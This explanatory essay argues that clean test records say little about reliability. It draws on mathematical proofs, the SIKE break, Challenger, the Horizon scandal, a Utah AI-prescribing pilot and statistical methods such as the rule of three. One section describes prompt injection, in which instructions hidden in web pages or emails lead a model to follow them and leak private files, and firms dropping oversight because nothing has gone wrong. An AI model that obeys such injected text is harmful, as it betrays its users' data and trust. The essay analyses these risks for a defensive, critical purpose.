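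If the model is flawed, there is a 9% chance that the first two trials both miss the flaw. If those two disagree, the next two hospitals are in the same position as the first two, and the same holds for each later pair. Overall, there is about a 16% chance that the hospitals settle on adopting a flawed model. Two hundred adoptions may then rest on good trials outnumbering bad ones by just two. If the hospitals had published their results, they would have seen about 140 of the 200 trials go badly, and the flaw would have been obvious, provided the trials did not all tend to miss it for the same reason.

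Real people copy less than this. Georg Weizsäcker analysed 13 experiments of this type in 2010 and found that when participants would have earned more by following others against their own information, they failed to do so more than half the time. This reluctance can help a group, because each person's choice then reveals their own information to the next.

Doubts can also disappear as results pass from the people who produced them to the people who use them. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed this while studying nuclear missile guidance for *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). The engineers who calculated the missiles' accuracy knew how many assumptions the figures depended on. People who opposed the missiles or preferred bombers also doubted the figures. The most certain people were committed to the missile programme and used its figures but had not produced them. MacKenzie called this pattern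 the certainty trough, because a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work dips in the middle, where this group sits. A hospital committee that reads a developer's summary of its tests could easily be in the same position.

MacKenzie meant this as a rough pattern, and it has exceptions. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who spent time among climate modellers in the 1990s, reported in 2005 that some of them were too attached to their models to see weaknesses that other atmospheric scientists noticed.

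Finally, past success can lower a group's standard of caution. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. When people notice something that should not have happened and no harm follows, they come to regard it as normal. They then judge the next surprise against this new normal instead of the original standard.

### Proofs that nobody faulted

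De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe theorems through a social process, even though a proof is either valid or not. An author explains a new proof to colleagues and, if they find it plausible, circulates a draft. Referees read it, then other mathematicians, who restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their own proofs. They become more confident in the theorem if these uses lead to no contradictions.

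De Millo and colleagues cite an estimate that mathematicians published 200,000 theorems a year, of which only a tiny fraction came to be understood and believed by any sizeable group. Most of the rest had no known errors either, often because hardly anybody had looked for any.

Even well-known proofs can be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. It stood for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a fatal gap. Heawood used part of Kempe's argument to show that five colours suffice. Mathematicians who had trusted Kempe's proof were still right that four are enough, as Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved with a computer in 1976.

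Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, described a more recent case in a 2014 essay on why he had turned to checking proofs by computer. From 1993, several groups of mathematicians studied one of his papers in seminars and used its results. Around 1999, while lecturing on the paper at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, he discovered that the proof of a key lemma, an intermediate result that the larger proof depended on, was wrong. The lemma could not be saved as he had stated it, and none of the earlier readers had noticed. Voevodsky's explanation was that a technical argument by a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and looks like arguments known to be correct.

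Here, too, the damage was small. Voevodsky proved a weaker lemma that was enough for everything mathematicians had used the original for.

Voevodsky also described a mistake that lasted longer. In 1991 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about higher-dimensional shapes. In 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample, but did not identify the faulty step in their proof. Voevodsky remained sure that the theorem was right until the autumn of 2013, when he accepted that it was wrong. The counterexample had been public for 15 years, but it was not clear to mathematicians whom to believe.

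Experts can fail to find an error even when they know there is one. De Millo and colleagues describe two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object, so at least one of their proofs had to be wrong. The groups exchanged proofs. Each had a strong motive to find a mistake in the other's proof, but neither could. Mathematicians leaned towards the American result only after a third group proved it a different way. A failed search for errors in a long calculation is therefore weak evidence that the calculation is right.

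De Millo and colleagues concluded that formal verification, in which a computer checks every logical step, would never inspire the same confidence, because nobody would read or discuss the result. Thirty years later, in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) agreed that proof is a social activity but thought computers could support it. Some proofs had become too long for people to check. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, took about 100 authors and more than 10,000 pages.

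Another example is Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres. The proof depended on extensive computer calculation. After three years, reviewers for the *Annals of Mathematics* said they believed it but had been unable to check it thoroughly. The journal published a shorter version and put the code online unreviewed. Like the readers of Voevodsky's paper, these reviewers had found no error, but they reported how far their search had gone.

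### Eleven years of looking in the wrong field

Cryptographers depend on failed searches for flaws more openly than mathematicians do. They cannot prove that most codes are secure, so they publish a design, invite everyone to attack it and trust it more as the attacks fail. SIKE, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, withstood attacks for years. Cryptographers hoped it would also resist quantum computers, which could break the methods then in general use.

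SIKE relied on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. Each computer kept one map secret and published the curve it led to, along with the places where it sent certain agreed points. The other computer needed these points to complete its calculation. An eavesdropper could see them too, but supposedly could not use them to work out the map.

David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed the underlying method in 2011. SIKE entered a public competition run by the standards institute NIST in 2017, and specialists from universities and companies tried to break it for the next five years. In early July 2022, NIST advanced it to a fourth round. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered the secret for SIKE's smallest recommended setting in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor.

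They combined the published points with a theorem from a part of algebraic geometry that few cryptographers knew. Ernst Kani had proved it in 1997, 14 years before anyone proposed the method. Jao said afterwards that somebody could have noticed the attack at any time. Many able people had tried to break SIKE, but nearly all of them had similar training and so shared a blind spot. Recruiting more people like them would have added less assurance than the growing number of failed attacks suggested.

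The cryptographers had some reason for concern. In 2017 Christophe Petit showed that the published points could be used to break certain unusual variants of the method. But his attack did not work on the settings that SIKE used, and researchers had looked for an extension that did, so it would be harsh to say they ignored the warning.

The break did little harm because people had limited their trust in SIKE. NIST had not made it a standard. When Google and Cloudflare tried it on real internet connections in 2019, they combined it with an established method, so an attacker would have had to break both.

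The competition also shows how much public scrutiny can achieve. NIST accepted 69 designs in 2017, and outside researchers broke or weakened many of them early on, some within weeks. Anyone who distrusted new designs because of SIKE would also have to count these successes. But Wentworth's point about repairs applies here, since any flaws left in the surviving designs are probably hard to find.

### Challenger and the damaged seals

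On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets that rubber O-rings should have sealed. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had been inspecting these rings since the first flights. After the second flight, in November 1981, they found one that hot gas had eroded.

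The design of the space shuttle's booster rockets did not allow for any erosion of the O-rings that sealed their joints. But each time engineers found some, they looked for a cause, estimated how much a ring could lose and still seal the joint, and concluded that the risk was acceptable. In one experiment, a ring failed only when they cut it about three times as deep as the worst erosion they had seen by then, and NASA described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all. A bridge does not have a safety factor of three if one of its beams cracks a third of the way through under a normal load.

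All 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last had returned safely. After years of studying how the engineers made their decisions, Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that people mostly followed the safety rules, contrary to the popular account in which managers knowingly broke them to keep to a schedule. They filed the reports, held the reviews and made each decision by comparing the latest damage with damage they had already accepted, so by 1985 they were accepting O-ring damage that would have alarmed them in 1981.

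The night before the launch, with below-freezing temperatures forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. NASA officials replied that the data did not show a link between cold and damage. The engineers' charts concentrated on flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cold weather. Including the undamaged flights would have made the link much clearer, because all four of the coldest flights had damaged rings, compared with three of the 19 or so warmer ones. Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers and approved the launch.

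Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about one in 100 among working engineers to one in 100,000 among managers. This resembles MacKenzie's trough, because the managers, who supported the programme but were further from the hardware, were more certain of its safety. The 24 safe returns in a row could not show which estimate was right, because they were likely on either one.

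NASA repeatedly found damaged O-rings when it searched the shuttle for flaws, but people let the shuttle's record of safe landings reassure them about seals that were visibly failing.

### Horizon and the computer that courts presumed was right

In 1999, the Post Office in the United Kingdom introduced Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu, to record the takings of thousands of local branches, many run by self-employed sub-postmasters. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the sub-postmaster and often prosecuted them. Courts convicted more than 700 people between 2000 and 2015, according to the Solicitors Journal. One of them, Seema Misra, went to prison while pregnant because she could not show what had caused the shortfall at her branch.

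A change in the law made these cases easier to win. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was operating properly before they could use a document it had produced. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repealing the section. The Post Office supported the repeal, which took effect in 2000, just as the Horizon prosecutions began. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone produces evidence that it was not. The foreword to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this presumption as "the computer is always right".

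The Law Commission foresaw that defendants would know little about how a computer worked. It thought that in such cases very little evidence should be enough to overturn the presumption, and expected this to work fairly. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, from Bentham's Gaze, a blog by security researchers at University College London, explains why it did not. Some software bugs produce results that look like normal behaviour. A sub-postmaster who saw only a shortfall could not tell which records might reveal its cause, and so could not ask for them. The barrister Paul Marshall, cited in the Solicitors Journal, traces the presumption to the mistaken beliefs that operators can see most computer errors and that operators cause most of them.

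Evidence to the public inquiry showed that the Post Office knew of bugs in Horizon that sub-postmasters could not have noticed, and did not tell the people it was prosecuting. Helpline staff told many sub-postmasters who called that nobody else was having trouble. In effect, the Post Office treated reports of a failing system as evidence of dishonest staff, which made Horizon look reliable in court. A hospital could do something similar on a much smaller scale if it blamed a model's bad answers on badly worded questions.

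Horizon's record of reliability was discredited only after 555 claimants sued the Post Office together. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that software errors could have caused the shortfalls. The Court of Appeal began overturning groups of convictions in 2021, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the others in 2024.

The presumption has been harder to remove. The government asked for evidence on it between January and April 2025, and proposed that any reform should cover AI-generated output. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti moved an amendment in the House of Lords to abolish the presumption and let courts test challenged computer evidence (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She withdrew it after the minister indicated that the government preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure. The bill became law in April (Westminster Brief, *Victims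 and Courts Act 2026*, 2026).

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that it approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the Lords who had taken part in the debate. The draft was meant to promote compliance with existing law on hearsay and computer evidence, a narrower aim than ending the presumption. The Committee's next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), made on 29 June, did not change the hearsay rules. The presumption therefore remained in force after both the bill and that round of rule changes.

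There is a serious argument for keeping some version of the presumption that computers work properly. Prosecutors use computer evidence in almost every criminal case, and the Committee worried about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to prove each time that the computer worked. But courts could ask for proof only when someone has reasonable grounds to challenge the evidence. Bentham's Gaze suggests that the side relying on the computer should then disclose its records of known bugs, audits and changes to the system. Lord Arbuthnot also told the Lords that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function.

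The Ministry of Justice rightly blamed the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and noted that no change to the presumption could protect a court from a party that misled it. But the presumption also made concealment easier, because the Post Office did not have to prove that Horizon worked, and the people who needed evidence of its bugs did not know what to request.

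The same attitude may have outlasted the scandal. Parallel Parliament records Lord Beamish's complaint that the Post Office is opposing the first appeal over Capture, the system some branches used before Horizon. He told the Lords that when he first raised the problems with Capture, the Post Office said it had no information about the system. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron warned that a presumption of reliability makes even less sense now that computers can generate plausible falsehoods. Harold Thimbleby, a computer scientist, suggests that people might still accept the presumption because computers do such impressive things that they intuitively seem very reliable.

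### Firms that have not yet been attacked

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to language models in 2025. His main concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text that a model will read. The model may follow them as if they came from its user. If it can send messages or run commands, it might leak private files.

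In a passage from *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* quoted by Willison (2025), Rehberger argues that companies treat model output as reliable although they know it is not. They let models take actions with real consequences. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they gradually reduce or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". They mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Willison, a software developer who has written about prompt injection for years, also worried that nobody would take the problem seriously until an attack caused enough economic harm to make headlines.

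An absence of attacks is particularly weak evidence of security, because attackers choose when to act. A bridge is tested by its load every day, but a company that nobody has attacked may have a secure system or may not have been worth the trouble. Criminals may also wait until models control more money. Thieves who succeed have good reason to keep quiet, so some attacks may have happened without anyone else knowing.

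A company can reduce human oversight without becoming less cautious. Anthropic's auto mode replaced users' approval with a program that caught far more of the dangerous commands than users did. Rehberger's criticism applies to companies that remove a check only because nothing has gone wrong. Those companies could also have known about the weakness he describes, since he and other researchers had repeatedly shown prompt injection working against real products.

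### Flaws that nobody found and warnings that nobody heeded

In some of these cases the community had no sign of the flaw, while in others somebody had found it and the failure came afterward.

| Case | What people knew before the flaw was accepted or did harm | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Kempe's proof, 1879–1890 | No published objection | Undetected flaw |
| Voevodsky's lemma, 1993 to about 1999 | No reported mistake | Undetected flaw |
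| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem, 1991–2013 | A counterexample from 1998 | Undetected at first, then a warning disbelieved |
| SIKE, 2011–2022 | Attacks on unusual variants only | Undetected flaw |
| Challenger, 1981–1986 | Damaged seals and the engineers' objections | Warning explained away |
| Horizon, 1999–2019 | Bugs known to the Post Office, and sub-postmasters' complaints | Warning withheld from courts and defendants |
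| Prompt injection | Researchers' demonstrations | Warning discounted, if Rehberger is right |

Kempe's proof, Voevodsky's lemma and SIKE are the closest parallels to a language model in which testers have found no systematic failures. They support premise 4, because capable people searched for years and still missed a flaw. Better manners, more honesty or a stronger safety culture would not have helped much, since nobody was hiding or dismissing anything.

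Challenger and Horizon are more famous but fit the argument less well, because in both cases people explained away visible signs of failure, such as Challenger's damaged seals. A hospital whose dosing model has never made a noticeable error has no such signs to explain away. The two cases become relevant once errors appear and people have to decide whether to count them as failures of the model. They are also relevant if the record only looks clean, since a hospital that hears of no errors cannot tell from that alone whether the developer found none or classed them as users' mistakes.

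Mathematicians lost some time and cryptographers lost a promising design to undetected flaws, while warnings that people explained away or withheld led to seven deaths and hundreds of wrongful convictions. The undetected flaws did less harm because a wrong lemma doesn't endanger lives and SIKE's users had a second layer of protection. If a hospital used the dosing model's answers to treat patients without such a backup, an undetected flaw could do as much harm as an ignored one.

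These cases also cannot show how often communities are wrong, because people remember them for having gone wrong. People rarely write about a lemma that many mathematicians used for 30 years and that turned out to be correct. De Millo and colleagues collected many of the mathematical failures but still thought that scrutiny worked, and pointed out that other mathematicians had corrected the errors. They were fairly confident in the equations for structural stress because bridges stand up.

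Their best example of well-founded confidence is the law of quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about whole numbers. Gauss found at least half a dozen proofs of it, and by 1979 mathematicians knew more than fifty. A mistake in one proof would not affect another that used different methods. If 200 hospitals tested the dosing model with the same list of questions, their agreement would be more like 200 readings of one proof than 200 different proofs.

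## What a record without failures proves, in numbers

When testers find no failures, a simple calculation from the number of tests gives an upper limit on how often the system fails. This limit is valid only if the tests resemble real use and the testers recognise every failure. Much of the disagreement about whether people should trust a tested model is about how far these conditions hold.

### The rule of three

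Suppose a system fails on a fraction *p* of its inputs, and testers draw *n* inputs independently and at random from those it will receive in use. Each test has a 1 − *p* chance of passing, so the chance that all *n* pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup>. A system that fails on 1% of its inputs has about a 37% chance of passing 100 tests and about a 5% chance of passing 300.

Statisticians usually treat a failure rate as implausible if it would produce a clean record less than 5% of the time. To find the highest rate that remains plausible:

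1. Set (1 − *p*)<sup>n</sup> equal to 0.05.
2. Take the natural logarithm of both sides, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, or about −3.
3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *np* is about 3.
4. Divide by *n*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

When a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, the rule of three gives 3/*n* as the 95% upper bound on its failure rate. A system with a higher rate would have failed at least one of those tests more than 95% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

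After 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people use the model 10 million times a day, up to 10,000 failures a day are consistent with its record. The true number might be zero, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tests. A person who judged one answer a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to finish.

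### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system treats only adults, does not cover severe acne, and chooses from a list of approved topical treatments. Doctors supervise it less closely as the number of patients grows. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that the second stage adds 500 patients to the first 100, for a total of about 600.

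| Patients | What doctors review | Upper bound if they find no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it | 3% |
| Next 500 or so | Prescriptions already issued, every day | 0.6% from these patients alone, 0.5% from all 600 |
| Everyone after that | A sample of prescriptions, every week | Depends on the size of the sample |

An error rate of 3% might be acceptable for acne creams, especially since patients check in weekly and see a clinician if the treatment isn't working. A rare but serious error is harder to rule out. Suppose one patient in 2,000 has a dangerous disease that looks like acne. There is a 74% chance that none of the first 600 patients has it, and supervision would then loosen before the system had been tested on a single case.

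The record may contain failures. Nolla says licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If they disagreed with 4%, the chance of 100 patients in a row without a disagreement would be under 2%. Some disagreements will be differences of preference, so somebody has to decide which ones count as errors. The company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. That many cases without a failure would give an upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate, but if the 96% figure comes from those cases, they could include about 400 disagreements.

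Another Utah pilot, for renewing prescriptions, allows some disagreement. DevStyleR reports that the company must exceed 98% agreement with doctors on the first 250 requests and reach 99% on the next 1,000. A system could pass with four disagreements in the first group and ten in the second. The same kind of calculation gives upper bounds on the disagreement rate of about 3.6% and 1.7%, compared with 1.2% and 0.3% if there were no disagreements.

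All these bounds assume that doctors notice every error. If they notice only a fraction *d* of errors, a clean record over *n* patients limits the rate of noticed errors to 3/*n*, so the bound on the rate of all errors is 3/(*dn*). If doctors catch half of the acne system's errors, the bound is 6% after 100 patients and 1% after 600. If they catch one in ten, it is 30% after 100 patients and 5% after 600.

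Doctors may miss errors in this kind of review. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which doctors who received wrong recommendations from a language model lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy, despite 20 hours of training in using AI. A doctor who reads the acne system's recommendation before approving it could be swayed in the same way. Fadul is also one of the doctors overseeing the pilot, so the review is not fully independent of the company.

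In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the state grants the company relief from certain rules but expressly does not endorse its technology. The company may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical or medical harm. Patients who see that a state-monitored program has loosened its supervision may still take this as a sign that the system is safe. That would be reasonable only if they knew how little 600 patients can show.

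### Failure rates too low to test for

Aircraft need much lower failure rates than acne prescriptions do. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for systems on airliners. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

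A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so someone testing a single copy of a system with this failure rate would wait that long, on average, to see it fail once. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated the testing time for a requirement ten times as strict, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is then 1.14 million years with one copy, 114,000 years with ten copies running at once and 114 years with 10,000. Estimating the rate well would take even longer, because a single failure gives only a very rough estimate.

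Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers repaired a program each time it failed. The chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take 340,000 years. The faults that appear most often are found first, so each remaining one takes longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A company with 5,000 copies in use would see each of those faults about once a year.

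Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a clean record says about the future. If a program has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failing, and the observer had no earlier opinion about its reliability, the probability that it will last another *t* hours is:

*t*<sub>0</sub> / (*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, it must already have run for a billion without failing. An observer with good reasons to expect reliability could be more optimistic, but nearly all of that optimism would have to come from those reasons rather than from the test. For example, someone who tests a program for 1,000 hours and wants an even chance that it will last a million must essentially have believed this before the test.

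A developer's reputation is limited evidence too. If all *n* of a developer's earlier products met a requirement, and nothing else is known about its methods, the estimated chance that the next one will is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance of failure. The estimate treats the products as similar, which Littlewood and Strigini think is probably too generous, because a new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters.

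Software can be very reliable even if nobody can show this beforehand. Bell's telephone switches in the United States, which contained complex software, reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. A developer might build a system that fails once in a billion hours, but nobody could confirm that rate until a great many copies had been in use for a long time.

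Language models are easier to test in one respect, because a computer can put questions to them much faster than users would. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with only one input a day, tested at ten inputs a second, would need about 16 months to reach its expected first failure instead of more than a million years. They thought this was little help with aircraft controls, which receive at least ten inputs a second in flight. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found their main conclusion still valid, but noted that faster computers had made much longer tests feasible. The doubt then shifts to whether the testers' method of recognising a right answer can be trusted. A developer could put 30 million dosing questions to a model fairly quickly, but would still need 30 million correct doses to compare with the answers.

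### Tests that never reach the failure

The rule of three also requires testers to draw their inputs from real use. Testers often write the inputs themselves, and then the chance of finding a failure depends on how often they reach the inputs that cause it, which may be very different from how often users do. If testers reach such inputs once in a million tries, 10,000 tests have a 99% chance of missing them (0.999999<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ 0.99). Testers would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of reaching one.

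One patient in 5,000 at the invented hospital has both kidney failure and the antifungal prescription. A random sample of 10,000 patients from the hospital's records would include two such patients on average, and would have an 86% chance of including at least one. But the testers wrote the questions themselves, and none of their questions involved such a patient.

The hospital could still apply the rule of three to its 10,000 clean answers and get a bound of 0.03%. The true error rate is 0.02%, so the bound happens to be correct. At a kidney clinic where one patient in 50 has both conditions, the same model would be wrong 2% of the time, nearly 70 times the bound. Littlewood and Strigini make the general point that software is reliable only with respect to a particular environment. Nobody knew how to convert a test in one environment into a prediction for another.

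Repetition can also make a record look longer than it is. Suppose developers write 300 questions and ask the model each one in ten wordings. If the model always treats the ten wordings alike, the 3,000 clean answers amount to 300 tests, and the bound is 1% instead of 0.1%.

### How likely a flaw was beforehand

The rule of three does not account for how likely the model was to have a flaw before testing. Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability of a claim after new evidence, combines that earlier probability with the chance that testing would have found the flaw.

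Suppose that three in ten models of a certain kind have a serious hidden failure, and that testing detects it in 90% of the models that have it. Out of 1,000 models:

1. 300 have the flaw and 700 do not.
2. Testing exposes 270 of the 300, and the other 30 pass.
3. All 700 sound models pass as well, so 730 have clean records.
4. Among those 730, the 30 flawed ones make up about 4%.

If testing detects the flaw only 10% of the time, it catches 30 of the 300 flawed models and misses 270. That leaves 970 models with clean records, 28% of which are flawed. A clean record lowers the hospital's estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 30% to 28%.

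Both kinds of testing could use 10,000 questions and find no failures. To tell them apart, a hospital needs to know the detection rate, and planting flaws is one way to measure it. The hospital also needs a starting probability of a flaw. The 30% used here is invented, and people who start with a different figure can reasonably reach a different result. Weak testing will leave them disagreeing, because it provides too little evidence to bring their estimates closer together.

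### Testers who miss the same things

A hospital that doubts one tester can hire more, which works very well if testers miss flaws independently. Suppose the model has a flaw and each tester has a 50% chance of finding it. Two testers will both miss it 25% of the time, and ten will all miss it about 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose there is a 40% chance that the flaw, if it exists, lies in a shared blind spot where none of the testers would find it. The chance that *k* testers all miss it is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5<sup>k</sup>. As *k* increases, the second part shrinks towards zero but the 0.4 stays. Starting again from a 30% chance of a flaw, the chance that remains after a clean result is:

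| Testers | With no shared blind spot | With a 40% chance of one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 18% | 23% |
| 2 | 10% | 19% |
| 5 | 1% | 15% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 15% |
| Any larger number | Approaches zero | Approaches 14.6% |

The limit of 14.6% comes from Bayes' theorem. Out of 1,000 models, 300 have the flaw, and in 120 of these it lies in the blind spot. Those 120 pass along with the 700 sound models, so 14.6% of the 820 models that pass have the flaw. Hiring more than five testers barely lowers this percentage. The cryptographers who tried to break SIKE were in roughly the same position as these testers.

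Testers can miss the same errors without sharing a complete blind spot, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose 90% of questions are easy and each of two testers misses 1% of the errors on them, while the other 10% are hard and each tester misses half. Each tester then misses 5.9% of errors overall. Both miss the same error 2.5% of the time, about seven times the 0.35% expected if their misses were independent, even though neither influences the other.

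In a 1986 experiment described by Amoei and colleagues, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write 27 versions of the same program, then ran a million tests on each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. According to Littlewood and Strigini, adding independently written versions can still make a system more reliable, but by much less than you would calculate by multiplying their failure rates.

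Doctors and language models make mistakes for different reasons, so a doctor and a model might work better together than two doctors or two models. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written medical cases in which the models' errors differed more from humans' errors than from each other's. But in breast screening, growths that are difficult for radiologists also tend to be difficult for AI. Doctors and models can also influence each other. In a sample of 58 cases from a trial, a model's answer included all of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when it answered after the doctor, and 3% of the time when it answered first.

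To find out how often two checkers are wrong together, a hospital has to record both checkers' errors on the same cases. In Amoei and colleagues' invented example, doctors err on 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the model errs on 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many.

Showing that errors do *not* overlap takes far more data. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if it and the doctors are wrong together more than 1.2 times as often as independence predicts, and requiring a larger sample if the result is uncertain. At these error rates, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. So a hospital that assumes its pharmacists and its model fail independently will usually have too little evidence for that assumption.

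### Severe tests

The philosopher Deborah Mayo offers a way to judge a record without first guessing how likely a flaw was. In her view, a claim has passed a severe test if it would very probably have done worse on the test had it been false.

Severity belongs to a particular claim and not to a test in general. Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests drawn at random from real use, with judges who recognise every error. The record supports some claims about its error rate much better than others:

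| Claim | Minimum chance of at least one failure if the claim were false |
|---|---|
| The error rate is below 0.1% | Over 99.99% |
| The error rate is below 0.03% | 95% |
| The error rate is below 0.01% | 63% |
| The error rate is below 0.001% | 10% |

The second row is the rule of three. The table has no row for the claim that the model has no failures, because a model with a rare enough failure would almost certainly pass.

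The hospital's 10,000 questions include many patients with failing kidneys, so they severely test the claim that the model can handle such patients. None of the questions tests its doses for patients with both conditions. So "the model passed 10,000 tests" and "nobody has tested it" could both be true, depending on which patients the speaker means.

Bayesians object that severity ignores how common flaws are, which a hospital needs to know. Suppose 990 of every 1,000 models have a flaw and a test detects it 90% of the time. The test is fairly severe, but 99 flawed models pass it along with the ten sound ones, so a model that passes still has a 91% chance of being flawed. Mayo replies that the frequency of flaws among other models does not measure how well testers have probed this one. Severity is the better guide to what the testers have achieved, but a hospital deciding whether to use the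 model probably also needs to know how common such flaws are.

### Estimating the failures still to come

A record with some failures in it can reveal more than a clean one. During the Second World War, while working on German codes, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a method for estimating how often something entirely new will turn up, and Good published it in 1953. It uses the number of types that have appeared exactly once:

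chance that the next observation is a new type ≈ types seen once / total observations

Suppose testers ask a model 1,000 random questions and sort the failures by type. Some types appear several times, and five appear only once. By the Good–Turing estimate, the chance that the next question will reveal a new type of failure is about 5/1,000, or 0.5%.

This works because any of the 1,000 tests could have been the last one run. Five of them each found a failure type that no other test found, so only those five would have revealed a new type if run last. If the next test resembles the earlier ones, it should have about a 5 in 1,000 chance of revealing a new type.

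The estimate covers the combined frequency of the unseen types of failure, not their number. An estimate of 0.5% could mean one type that occurs in one question out of 200, or 5,000 types that each occur in one question in a million. If developers had fixed every failure they found, one more repair might remove nearly all the remaining failures in the first case but would remove almost none in the second.

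When the record is clean, no failure has appeared exactly once, so the estimate is zero. That is only a best guess. By the rule of three, 1,000 clean tests are consistent with a failure rate as high as 0.3%. The failures that developers found before their repairs are therefore worth keeping on record. In the earlier example of a model with 100 flaws, a log of how often each of the 80 visible ones appeared could help developers estimate how many of the same sort they had missed, but not how many invisible ones remained, since those 20 would never enter the log.

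### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A clean test normally shows only that the model didn't fail that time. A language model can answer the same question differently on each attempt, so even after a safe answer, there may be a small chance that it will give a harmful one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used these small chances to predict failures that had not yet occurred.

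They call the chance that a question produces a certain behaviour its elicitation probability. Developers can estimate it by asking the question many times, or by reading the probability that the model assigns to a particular answer. The forecast then works as follows:

1. Collect a few hundred test questions and measure the elicitation probability of each.
2. Take the ten highest.
3. Fit a curve to how the highest probabilities rise as the number of questions grows.
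4. Extend the curve to the number of questions expected in real use.

The curve is a power law in the logarithm of the probability. In an invented example, developers test 1,000 questions and find that the probability of a harmful answer exceeds one in a million (10<sup>−6</sup>) for only the top 1% of questions, and one in 1,000 (10<sup>−3</sup>) for only the top 0.1%. The exponent halves from 6 to 3 as the questions become ten times rarer. If it keeps halving, it will be 1.5 for the top 0.01% and 0.75 for the top 0.001%, which correspond to probabilities of about 3% and 18%. Even if the developers have never seen a harmful answer, they can forecast that the worst of 100,000 questions will produce one about 18% of the time.

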